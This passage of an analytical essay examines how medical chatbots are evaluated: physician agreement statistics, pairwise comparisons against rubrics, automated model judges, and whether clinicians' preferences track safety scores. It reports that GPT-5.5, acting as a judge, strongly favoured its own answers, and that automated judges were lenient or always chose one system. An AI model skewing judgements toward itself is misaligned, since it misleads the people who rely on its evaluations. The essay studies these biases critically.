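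The quadratic-weighted kappas were 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the first range moderate to high, but it is close to the DSM-5 figure for depression. Verifiability had about the same raw agreement as the other criteria despite its lower kappa, so raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability here. The kappas are also imprecise. Each question had 1.9 ratings on average, spread over six possible pairs of systems and two display modes, which implies that two physicians judged the same comparison in only about 100 to 150 cases. Each kappa therefore has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so physicians may have agreed about verifiability no more than they would by chance.

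Agreement was no better in the hospital study, where Vishwanath and colleagues had physicians score answers one at a time. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, so one physician's score did little to predict another's for the same answer.

Physicians still disagree when they apply HealthBench's written criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's creators reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians. In their own analysis, Borgohain and Mariathas found agreement of about 78%. But physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and the kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.38. The two groups probably defined agreement differently.

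Some of this disagreement seems avoidable. When a HealthBench question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high as for a question with no such uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds hardly changed (1.01 times). So a question about how long to continue drugs after a stent would probably get more consistent votes if it stated the patient's bleeding risk. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions would not remove most of the disagreement.

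On MOOVE, clinicians score answers as well as comparing them. Elhassan and colleagues found that agreement on these scores, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was lower for accuracy, instruction following and the handling of uncertainty than for fairness, confidence and awareness of context. Agreement on harmlessness was moderate. The result for accuracy is somewhat surprising, since facts can be checked. Some of the disagreement may be slight, because Fleiss' kappa counts a one-point difference in scores as the same disagreement as a larger one. Still, one clinician's judgment that an answer is accurate is weak evidence of its accuracy.

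### Why averages can be stable when single votes are not

A rating can be precise even when agreement on single answers is low, because it depends only on how often physicians prefer a chatbot overall, not on whether they agree about which questions it answered better. Suppose every physician has a 60% chance of preferring chatbot A on every question, and each vote is independent. Two physicians then agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. Chance alone predicts the same figure, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero. But 1,000 such votes would put A's share at 60%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, giving A a clear lead of about 70 Elo points.

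The 12 physicians in the hospital study also agreed more on how the systems ranked than on single answers. Their alpha on single answers was at most 0.20, but their rankings of the six systems had a concordance of 0.65, on a scale from 0 (no common order) to 1 (identical rankings). Each physician scored about 25 answers per system. If one physician's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the gap between that physician's average scores for the top three and bottom three systems has a standard error of about 0.11. The actual gap was 0.33, so nearly every physician should have scored the top three higher on average.

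The differences within each group of three were much smaller, which helps explain why the concordance wasn't closer to 1. If all 12 physicians had agreed on which three systems were best but ordered the systems within each group at random, the concordance would have been about 0.79.

Averaging across physicians doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for neat layout. The 12 physicians may have agreed on the ranking because the general-purpose models gave better advice or because those models presented it more clearly, and the concordance would be the same either way.

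Specialists have collectively shifted how they diagnose retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. They look for "plus disease", in which the blood vessels of the retina become swollen and twisted. *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* compares two groups of experts who judged the same images about ten years apart. The two groups' severity rankings had a correlation of 0.94, but the later group diagnosed plus disease at milder stages. This change would not have been visible from the rankings alone, although some babies would have received a different diagnosis.

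### Whether comparisons are more reliable than scores

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested pairwise comparisons against absolute judgements of the same disease. Six experts classified 34 retinal images as normal, pre-plus or plus. Their agreement was poor, with an average weighted kappa of 0.27 and a range from 0.06 to 0.63. The experts also compared the images in pairs, and the researchers used Elo ratings to turn each expert's choices into a ranking. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.74.

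A companion paper with the same main title, *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), attributes the disagreement about classification to experts using different cut-off points, which don't matter when they only have to say which of two images looks worse.

However, the gap between a kappa of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.84 exaggerates the advantage of comparisons. Kappa measures agreement on single classifications, while the correlation is between rankings built from many votes, so some of the improvement comes from averaging. When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues averaged the experts' classifications of each image, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.92 with the order from the comparisons, which means that enough absolute judgements together contained nearly the same information.

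On a larger set of 100 retinal images, a group of graders that included non-physicians produced rankings with an average correlation of 0.97. The retinal images differed mainly along one visible dimension, whereas chatbot answers differ in accuracy, caution, length and much else. Two physicians who value these differently will disagree even in a direct comparison.

Differences in physicians' strictness may also matter less for chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found that these differences accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades. The criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or to a physician's reaction to it. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Pairwise comparisons cancel out a physician's general strictness, but most of the disagreement on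 HealthBench has other causes. Strictness may have a larger effect on a four- or five-point scale than on HealthBench's choice between "met" and "not met".

#### The legal study behind the case against rubrics

Feng and colleagues write that rubrics are substantially less accurate than comparisons, particularly in fields that require expertise. They cite *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of lawyers. Yang's team instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them, using a detailed rubric on some tasks and comparing pairs on others.

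| | Comparisons | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pooling turns a moderate difference in the accuracy of single judgements into a large difference in correlation. For each task, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

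The better answers were also usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. Without that part of the advantage, the lawyers would have picked the better answer about 56% of the time, hardly more often than with the rubric. The 56% figure isn't a fair final score, because the rubric result may also include an effect of length, and a longer legal answer may really be better. But because so much of the comparisons' advantage may come from a preference for length, the study can't establish that they measure quality more accurately than the rubric.

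The lawyers also often disagreed with each other. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. Comparisons are faster and probably give a more stable ranking than a poorly designed rubric. The evidence that comparisons are more accurate in medicine is limited, since it comes from images of one eye disease and a study of legal work.

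### Automated judges on the same pairs

Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the pairs that the physicians had judged, again without naming the systems behind the answers. They compared the resulting rankings with the physicians' using Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. Four systems form six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 orderings in all. The published averages correspond to these counts:

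| Judge | Average tau | Orderings matching the physicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| All three as a jury | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |

According to Feng and colleagues, the automated judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the rest. The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on every criterion, so a judge that did the same would match them on at least 15 of the 30 pairwise orderings. GPT-5.5 and the jury each matched fewer than 15, so each must have ranked another system first on at least one criterion. If Gemini ranked OpenEvidence first on every criterion, it matched the physicians on only 7 of the 15 orderings among the other three systems, about as many as guessing would give.

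These correlations are very uncertain because they compare only four systems. The tau for a random ranking of four systems has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the five criteria aren't independent tests, because a system that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Even Gemini's tau of 0.47 could be due to chance. The physicians' own ranking was also partly uncertain. On accuracy, Claude led Gemini by only 0.6 percentage points, so a judge that reversed them may not have been wrong.

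GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians put them last. This self-preference can't fully explain the tau of −0.20 between its ranking and the physicians'. A judge that copied the physicians' ranking but moved GPT-5.5 from last to first would have a tau of zero, so GPT-5.5 must also have ranked the other systems in a different order.

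The automated judges' win differences were more extreme than the physicians', which Feng and colleagues describe as overconfidence, but other causes may have contributed. Physicians' votes vary from person to person, which pulls the average win difference towards zero, whereas a single model applies the same preferences throughout. The researchers also told the models to use the full scale and to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers", which would reduce ties and widen the gaps even if the models shared the physicians' preferences.

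Combining the three models didn't help. Combining judges cancels out errors only if they make different ones, and these models may have shared some. On completeness, for example, both the models and the physicians tended to prefer longer answers. They agreed most on this criterion, but the shared preference for length makes their agreement weak evidence that the models' choices reflected what a patient's care required.

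### Comparing automated judges with individual physicians

A model can't reasonably be expected to agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, so a fairer test is whether it matches a group of physicians as well as another physician would. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, ran such a test on a therapy chatbot. Clinicians compared the chatbot's answers with those of the model it was built on, without knowing which was which. Fleiss' kappa between clinicians was 0.184 for safety and only 0.048 for overall preference.

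The team then compared an automated judge with the majority of the clinicians, leaving out ties. As a baseline, it compared each clinician with the majority of the others:

| Criterion | Automated judge | Individual clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| Overall preference | 70.3% | 65.5% |

On overall preference, the judge chose the new chatbot in every comparison, so its 70.3% is just the share in which most clinicians preferred the new chatbot. This score appears to beat the clinicians' own, but a program that always named the new chatbot would have matched it. Cohen's kappa was therefore zero. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute this to kappa's sensitivity to unbalanced choices and prefer another statistic that gives a higher figure. The zero is still informative, because the judge never identified a case in which clinicians preferred the older model. On safety, where its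 choices varied, the judge did worse than an individual clinician.

Automated judges do better when they apply a rubric, although this is a different task from choosing between two answers. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five open models on clinical reasoning tasks that physicians had already scored. On three of five tasks, the best of the three commercial models agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other. It fell short on difficult published cases (87% agreement, against 92% between physicians) and on decisions about managing patients (84% against 95%).

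No single model reached the physicians' level on all five tasks, so a user would have to know in advance which judge to choose for each. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference. A rubric may reduce self-preference because the judge has to look for stated points instead of deciding what makes an answer good.

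Other comparisons also favour automated judges. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks, on which a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.47 versus 0.43). In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models gave scores closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, though the second panel rescored only 30 cases.

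Measured agreement depends heavily on how agreement is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which automated judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time (median 83%). In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. When experts disagree, a judge can match at least one of them on most answers without being a good substitute for the group.

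Automated judges can also agree with each other while all being too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether chatbots showed suitable uncertainty when a question lacked necessary details. On a sample of 50 answers, all four automated judges approved more answers than the stricter of two clinicians. Adding a fifth judge with the same tendency would make the lenient verdict look more certain without making it more accurate. However, the sample is small, and comparing the judges with the stricter clinician makes leniency easier to find.

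Buckley and colleagues reduced the mismatch by training a smaller open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, matching or exceeding the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. A similar method could help a site like MedArena, which collects too few votes to rate new models quickly. Physicians would judge a sample of pairs, and the site would train a judge on some of them and test it on the rest. However, a judge trained this way also learns the physicians' biases. Buckley and colleagues suspect that their model gave one borderline diagnosis full marks because the physicians who trained it had been lenient.

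## When the same clinicians give both preferences and safety scores

On MOOVE, the EPFL platform, clinicians vote on answers and also score each one on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, so researchers can compare the answers clinicians prefer with those they consider safe. Elhassan and colleagues base their claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety on an August 2026 study of 26,804 votes on 13 models from more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries.

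Clinicians also write many of the questions. At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 cases. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which an emergency radiologist asks how to image an 18-year-old after a severe bicycle accident. The patient is fully conscious, but his circulation is unstable and he has severe pain in the upper abdomen.

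The scores run from −2 to +2. A −2 means an answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, and a −1 means it has notable problems, such as leaving out an important constraint. Zero is mixed, +1 is good with minor problems, and +2 is strong. Elhassan and colleagues count −1 or below as a failure, so an answer can fail on harmlessness even if its advice would not have injured anyone.

The model that clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred and 5.0% for the third. On these figures, a hospital that chose the top model would see failures two and a half times as often as one that chose the runner-up. But the figures don't show how often clinicians preferred the less safe of two answers, or whether the models faced equally difficult cases.

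### How often clinicians prefer the less safe answer

Elhassan and colleagues examined 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total, in which the clinician had also scored both answers. They calculated two rates for each safety criterion. The contradiction rate is the share of votes in which the clinician scored the chosen answer strictly lower than the rejected one. The "non-informativeness" rate is the share in which the clinician scored the chosen answer no higher, which includes both contradictions and equal scores. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the share of equal scores:

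| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower | Chosen answer no higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 41.5% |

According to Elhassan and colleagues, 39% to 46% of votes therefore carry "no positive safety signal". This is true, but it doesn't mean that all of those votes favoured the less safe answer. Suppose a clinician reads two correct lists of flu symptoms, gives both +2 for harmlessness and picks the clearer one. That vote counts toward the 46%, although neither answer was unsafe. Even a clinician who cared only about safety would have to choose between equally safe answers on other grounds. Because 42% of the pairs had equal harmlessness scores, the 46% figure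 could not have fallen below 42% however the clinicians voted, and their choices account for only the other four points.

When the scores differed, clinicians chose the answer with the higher harmlessness score in 93% of votes and the one with the higher accuracy score in 97%. So within a single comparison, a clinician's preference is a good guide to which answer they consider safer. Some of the exceptions may be mild, such as preferring an answer scored +1 to one scored +2, when neither score counts as a failure.

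In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer scored higher on none of the four criteria. The rates for the separate criteria imply that it scored lower on at least one in 4% to 11% of votes. The lower bound is the rate for harmlessness alone, and the upper bound assumes that no vote contradicted more than one criterion.

A clinician can prefer one of two answers even when both are equally unsafe, and the vote alone won't show the danger. Two language models answered the question about the bicycle accident, and both recommended a CT scan with contrast. An automated judge called both answers harmless and preferred the one with more technical detail, including the equipment supposedly available at that hospital. A clinician who thought the patient too unstable to take to a scanner could have scored both answers −1 and still preferred the more detailed one. That vote would have counted as a win for the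 detailed answer without contradicting the safety scores.

The 93% may also overstate how well preference matches safety, because the same person gave the vote and the scores. A clinician who prefers one answer may give it higher marks for everything. In Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' data from the same platform, clinicians scored the answers they chose higher on all nine criteria, including fairness (by 0.48 points), which few questions about scans or drug doses seem likely to test. Elhassan and colleagues found that answers with poor accuracy or harmlessness scores also tended to score poorly on everything else. They interpret this as the answer failing broadly, which is plausible, but a clinician's bad overall impression would produce the same pattern.

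If a clinician misses a wrong dose in a well-written answer, the answer may win the vote and also receive +2 for accuracy, so preference and safety will appear to agree. Such errors would be revealed if one group of clinicians voted and another checked the facts and scored the answers. However, some contradictions between votes and scores would then come from disagreement between the two groups, since clinicians agree only moderately about harmlessness and less about accuracy.

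The automated judge that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested is unsuitable for scoring the remaining four-fifths of the votes, although automated scoring would be cheap. On average, clinicians scored their chosen answers 0.76 points higher for harmlessness than the rejected ones, while the judge's scores differed by only 0.03. The researchers advise against using the judge to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

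### What predicts a clinician's choice

Elhassan and colleagues then asked which features of the answers best predicted the votes. They used logistic regression, which turns the differences between two answers into a probability that the clinician will choose one of them. With the two main safety scores, for example, the model is

P(A chosen) = logistic function of (b1 × difference in accuracy + b2 × difference in harmlessness)

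The computer finds the weights b1 and b2 by maximum likelihood, as in a Bradley–Terry fit. McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how much the features improve the prediction:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the features / log-likelihood without them)

It is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. If each answer had an even chance of winning beforehand, the pseudo-R² converts into the probability that the regression typically gave to the clinician's actual choice (a geometric mean over the votes):

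| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and report that they account for 51.6% of the explained preference, against 48.3% for safety. They calculate these percentages by dividing each separate pseudo-R² value by their total. But the values for safety and surface features add up to 1.139, compared with 0.731 for all the features together, because the two groups largely predict the same votes, as accurate answers also tended to be clear and complete.

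It is fairer to compare how much each group adds once the other is already in the model. Adding safety scores raises the pseudo-R² from 0.588 to 0.731, a gain of 0.143. Adding surface features raises it from 0.551 to 0.731, a gain of 0.180. The remaining 0.408, more than half of what the full model explains, could be attributed to either group. Surface features still add slightly more, but the result doesn't show that clinicians put presentation before safety.

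#### Whether completeness is a surface feature

The ranking of the two groups also depends on which group includes completeness. Suppose a patient with a history of stomach bleeding needs antiplatelet drugs after a stent, and one answer recommends a drug to protect the stomach while the other doesn't mention it. A clinician who prefers the first answer because it is more complete is judging safety. The NOHARM study found that most severe errors in AI advice were omissions. Omission is also a safety problem on MOOVE's own scale, where leaving out an important constraint is one of the reasons for a −1.

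Moving completeness to the safety group would probably reverse the ranking. Adding a feature to a regression can't lower its pseudo-R², and removing one can't raise it, so any change in the 0.037 gap between the groups would favour safety. Completeness also seems to matter a great deal to clinicians. In Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' data, relevance and completeness, which the clinicians scored together, differed most between chosen and rejected answers, by 1.05 points, compared with 0.87 for clarity and 0.84 for agreement with guidelines.

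An answer that looks complete isn't always safer. A model can list ten possible diagnoses and miss the urgent one, and a busy clinician may still give the list a high score for completeness. The rubric can't distinguish how much an answer covers from whether it covers what the patient needs.

It is easier to argue that length is a surface feature. Preferred answers on MOOVE were longer, as on MedArena, and Elhassan and colleagues call this a verbosity bias. But adding a contraindication also makes an answer longer, so testing for this bias requires comparing equally complete answers. Elhassan and colleagues' regression groups length with clarity and completeness, so it doesn't show how much length mattered by itself.

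*Beyond Accuracy*, a preprint from October 2025, offers weaker evidence of such a bias than it first seems to. It reports a correlation of −0.845 between clinicians' preferences and a combined score for safety and efficiency, but that score mostly reflected task efficiency, with which it had a correlation of 0.924. The two models with the best safety scores, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5, were also less efficient. Clinicians who liked long answers would therefore disagree with the combined score even if the long answers were safe.

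The rarity of refusal and escalation (sending the patient to a doctor or to emergency care) is a simpler explanation for their tiny pseudo-R² than clinicians' indifference to caution. When Elhassan and colleagues grouped the answers by question length, the models refused only about 1.5% of the time and escalated 1.1% to 1.4% of the time. Behavior this rare can't explain much of the variation in votes, even if clinicians strongly dislike it whenever it happens. The models failed more often on longer questions but refused and escalated at nearly the same rates, so they didn't become noticeably more cautious when cases got harder.

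If votes reward length more than they should, the problem affects training as well as rankings, because a model trained on preferences learns whatever the voters reward. Elhassan and colleagues warn that such a model could become more persuasive without becoming more reliable. CHUV used more than 12,500 of its clinicians' evaluations to train and assess a medical model, Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV. It reports that the trained model improved on 11 criteria, including safety, so the effect of training isn't necessarily bad.

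### Failure rates by specialty

An average failure rate can conceal a task on which every model does badly. Elhassan and colleagues therefore report failures separately for each specialty. The table shows five of them:

| Specialty | Failed on either | Failed on accuracy | Failed on harmlessness | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs (cardiology) | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
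| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

An ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and only models that can read images, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, took part in this test. Just 13.1% of the ECG answers passed on accuracy. If each answer appeared in one comparison, both answers must have been inaccurate in at least 74% of the comparisons, and a vote between two inaccurate answers still gives one of them a win. This shows how badly an overall ranking can mislead a cardiologist, although the models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

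Elhassan and colleagues label an answer "dangerous" if it fails on either harmlessness or accuracy. For ECGs, this label suggests more danger than the clinicians' own harmlessness scores do. The three rates imply that 21.4% of answers failed on both criteria and 65.5% on accuracy alone. Clinicians therefore gave a failing harmlessness score to only about a quarter of the inaccurate ECG answers, compared with about four-fifths in pathology. Perhaps most of the ECG errors would not have changed a patient's treatment. Clinicians may also have scored harmlessness by the advice in the answer, without considering what could happen if someone believed the wrong reading.

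Low failure rates need as much caution as high ones. General surgery had no failures in 41 answers, but a true failure rate of 7% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The platform's intensive care scores also come from only ten different questions and its haematology scores from three, so a single hard case could lower either specialty's average considerably.

Differences between specialties partly reflect what their clinicians asked. Questions averaged 15.5 words in endocrinology and 97.8 in intensive care. Infectious disease specialists scored the harmlessness of answers at an average of 1.58 for questions of up to 57 words and −0.19 for those longer than 114 words. Geriatrics scores showed no such decline, averaging 1.04 on short questions and 1.22 on long ones. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't measure how risky a specialty is. To judge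 its own risk, a hospital would need failure rates on the kinds of questions it deals with.

### Whether preferred models are less safe

Question difficulty matters even more when comparing models. Specialties chose which models to test, and models that read images received more of the complex cases. Of all contributions, 11.5% involved an image. Receiving harder cases raises a model's failure rate, but it doesn't favour either model in the preference rating, because both models in a vote answer the same question.

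An invented example shows how large the effect could be:

| | Failures on easy cases | Failures on hard cases | Share of hard cases | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 24% | 70% | 18.0% |
| Model B | 6% | 30% | 5% | 7.2% |

Model A is safer than model B on both kinds of case, so clinicians who compared the two on the same questions would be right to prefer it. Yet its overall failure rate is two and a half times model B's, the same gap as between the first and second models on MOOVE. The real mix of cases was probably less uneven than in this example, so the mix may explain only part of the gap on MOOVE. Comparing the models only on cases that both answered would show whether it does.

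#### Conflicting correlations

*Preferred, Not Safer* mainly claims that preference is misaligned with safety across the 13 models. Elhassan and colleagues describe the association as negative and report a rank correlation of −0.64 in one figure. But the rank correlation calculated from the preference scores and harmlessness failure rates in their table of results for each model is only about 0.06 in magnitude. With 13 models, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.55, so the table is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

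Other figures in the paper conflict. The text refers to negative mean scores, but the table contains only one, −0.09 for the accuracy of QwenVL Max, a model that reads images. When Elhassan and colleagues divided the answers by length, they found harmlessness failure rates of 22.6% for short answers and 49.7% for long ones. Both exceed the worst model's rate in the table, 18.0%. An average over all the models can't be higher than the worst model's rate, so the two sets of figures must cover different answers or define failure differently.

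The split by answer length includes four more rank correlations between preference and safety:

| Correlation of preference with | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Harmlessness | 0.25 | −0.14 |

None of these correlations is close to −0.64. Taken at face value, they suggest that clinicians' favourite models are more accurate when answers are short, but that this link disappears when answers are long. That would make sense if clinicians check short answers more thoroughly. But with so few models, even the difference between 0.62 and 0.01 could be due to chance.

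Some of these conflicts may exist because the researchers combined data from different dates. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, a paper by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, had reported 18,685 votes from 736 clinicians, also on 13 models. The August paper has 8,119 more votes but almost the same number of clinicians. Its appendix lists 732 clinicians and 18,748 case reviews, which is close to the workshop paper's vote total, so parts of the August analysis may use the older data.

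The workshop paper also makes a more cautious claim. Its abstract mentions neither the regression nor the adjusted rating, and concludes that nobody should treat a preference leaderboard as a proxy for safety without checking the two against each other. The published figures support this claim, because the most preferred model failed on harmlessness in almost one answer in five, which its rating did not show. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that clinicians' favourite models tend to be less safe. The votes suggest the opposite, since clinicians usually chose the answer they had scored as safer.

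### Flipping votes that contradict the safety scores

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to correct the rating. When a clinician preferred the answer scored as more harmful or less accurate, their adjusted version counts the other answer as the winner. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the corrected votes as usual. Several cautious models rose in the ranking, and some models with persuasive but weaker answers fell.

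The adjustment can change at most 6.1% of the scored votes, or about 315, which is the sum of the contradiction rates for harmlessness and accuracy. If the rating uses all 26,804 votes, that is 1.2% of them. A model that wins 55% of its votes would be 35 points above its average opponent. If the adjustment turned 6% of its comparisons from wins into losses, the model would win 49% and fall 7 points below that opponent. If the adjustment turned only 1.2%, the model would still lead by about 27 points. Large changes in rank are therefore likely only where models were close or where the contradictions were concentrated on a few of them.

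The rule also overrides the clinician's weighing of the two answers. A clinician might prefer an answer with a small inaccuracy because the alternative, though correct, leaves out the treatment. Flipping that vote assumes that the difference in accuracy matters more than everything else the clinician considered. Any such rule must also handle pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other less harmful.

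The people who choose these rules have an interest in the result. The August paper shares four of its five authors with *Fully Open Meditron*, and the models that MOOVE's clinicians rated include one from the Meditron family. Blinding kept the clinicians from favouring that model, but it doesn't cover decisions about how to analyse the votes. An independent team could fit the ratings under several rules and see which changes in rank persist.

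The safety-adjusted rating is still mainly a preference rating. In more than a third of the scored votes, the clinician considered the two answers equally harmless and chose between them on something other than harm. The adjusted rating is also still relative. If two models both misread an ECG and receive the same safety scores, the vote doesn't flip and the preferred model keeps its win. Elhassan and colleagues say that their adjusted ranking is not a definitive safety leaderboard and depends on the cases in their data.

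A hospital that has separate safety scores can set a maximum failure rate, exclude the models that exceed it, and rank the rest by preference. On MOOVE's figures, a 10% limit on harmlessness failures would exclude the most preferred model and keep the second and third. The limit would be fair only if the hospital had tested all the models on the same cases.

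## What a rating can and cannot show about safety

A hospital can't work out a chatbot's failure rate from its Elo rating, because rare dangerous answers barely change the rating. Suppose physicians prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60% of comparisons, which puts A 70 points ahead. Then suppose 2% of A's answers are dangerous and none of B's are, and that physicians reject every dangerous answer but judge the others as before. A now wins 98% × 60%, or 58.8%, of comparisons and still leads by 62 points.

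A loses less of its lead if physicians miss some of its dangerous answers. If they notice only half and judge the rest as sound, A leads by 66 points. If they notice none, A keeps its full lead.

| Share of A's answers that are dangerous | A's lead if physicians notice all of them | A's lead if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 points | 70 points |
| 2% | 62 points | 66 points |
| 5% | 49 points | 60 points |
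| 10% | 28 points | 49 points |
| 16.7% | level | 35 points |

Even if physicians caught every dangerous answer, A would keep its lead until one in six of its answers was dangerous. A model can therefore be popular and often unsafe. MOOVE's most preferred model, for example, failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time.

A harmless chatbot that physicians also preferred 58.8% of the time would have the same 62-point lead as A, and collecting more votes would not distinguish the two. In 1,000 comparisons, A loses 412, and only 20 of those losses involve a dangerous answer. The other 392 may come from clumsy wording or missing detail, but each counts against A's rating as much as a loss for recommending a fatal dose.

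### Counting harmful answers directly

The alternative is to have specialists check a sample of answers and count the harmful ones. Suppose they check 300 and find none. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, gives a shortcut for samples larger than 30:

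upper 95% limit on the rate = 3 / number of answers checked without finding harm

A clean record on 1,000 answers lowers the limit to 0.3%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They also apply it to subgroups, where the limits are much higher. If the 300 answers cover ten specialties equally, a clean record on the 30 cardiology answers shows only that the rate there is probably below about 10%.

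The upper limit on the rate of harmful answers also depends on how well the specialists detect harm. If they catch only half of the harmful answers, finding none in 300 puts the limit at 2% instead of 1%.

Comparing two chatbots takes many more answers. If their true harm rates are p1 and p2, the number each must give for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference is about

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

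| Harm rates to tell apart | Answers needed per chatbot |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 13% | 200 |

These figures assume that the chatbots fail independently. If both answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, fewer questions are needed. In the extreme case, where the safer chatbot fails only on questions that the other also fails, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 800 questions.

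A modest study can detect large differences in safety. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a physician-led evaluation of four chatbots on 222 patient questions, in which the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13% across chatbots. About that many questions are needed to distinguish the best from the worst. But those chatbots included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and if newer ones give unsafe answers less often, the same study would need several times as many questions.

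### Harm that a comparison doesn't reveal

A physician can prefer one answer even when both are unsafe. How often this happens depends on whether the chatbots fail on the same cases. If each makes a severe error in 20% of cases and the errors are independent, both answers contain one in 4% of comparisons. If the errors occur in the same cases, the figure is 20%. The rating does not show how often both answers are unsafe.

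Omissions are particularly hard to notice when both answers share them. If only one answer recommends a blood test, the physician will probably wonder why the other doesn't, but if neither recommends it, the physician has to remember the test unaided.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4 (worst), has examples of omissions that a pairwise comparison could miss and omissions it could expose. In one scenario, five of six models scored 2 and the sixth scored 3, so a physician comparing any two of the five would have seen omissions of equal severity. In another, GPT-5.2 scored 4 while four other models scored 1, so comparing it with one of those four would have had a good chance of exposing its omission. The scores are rough because most scenarios had only one scored answer per model, but they show that models can share a serious omission.

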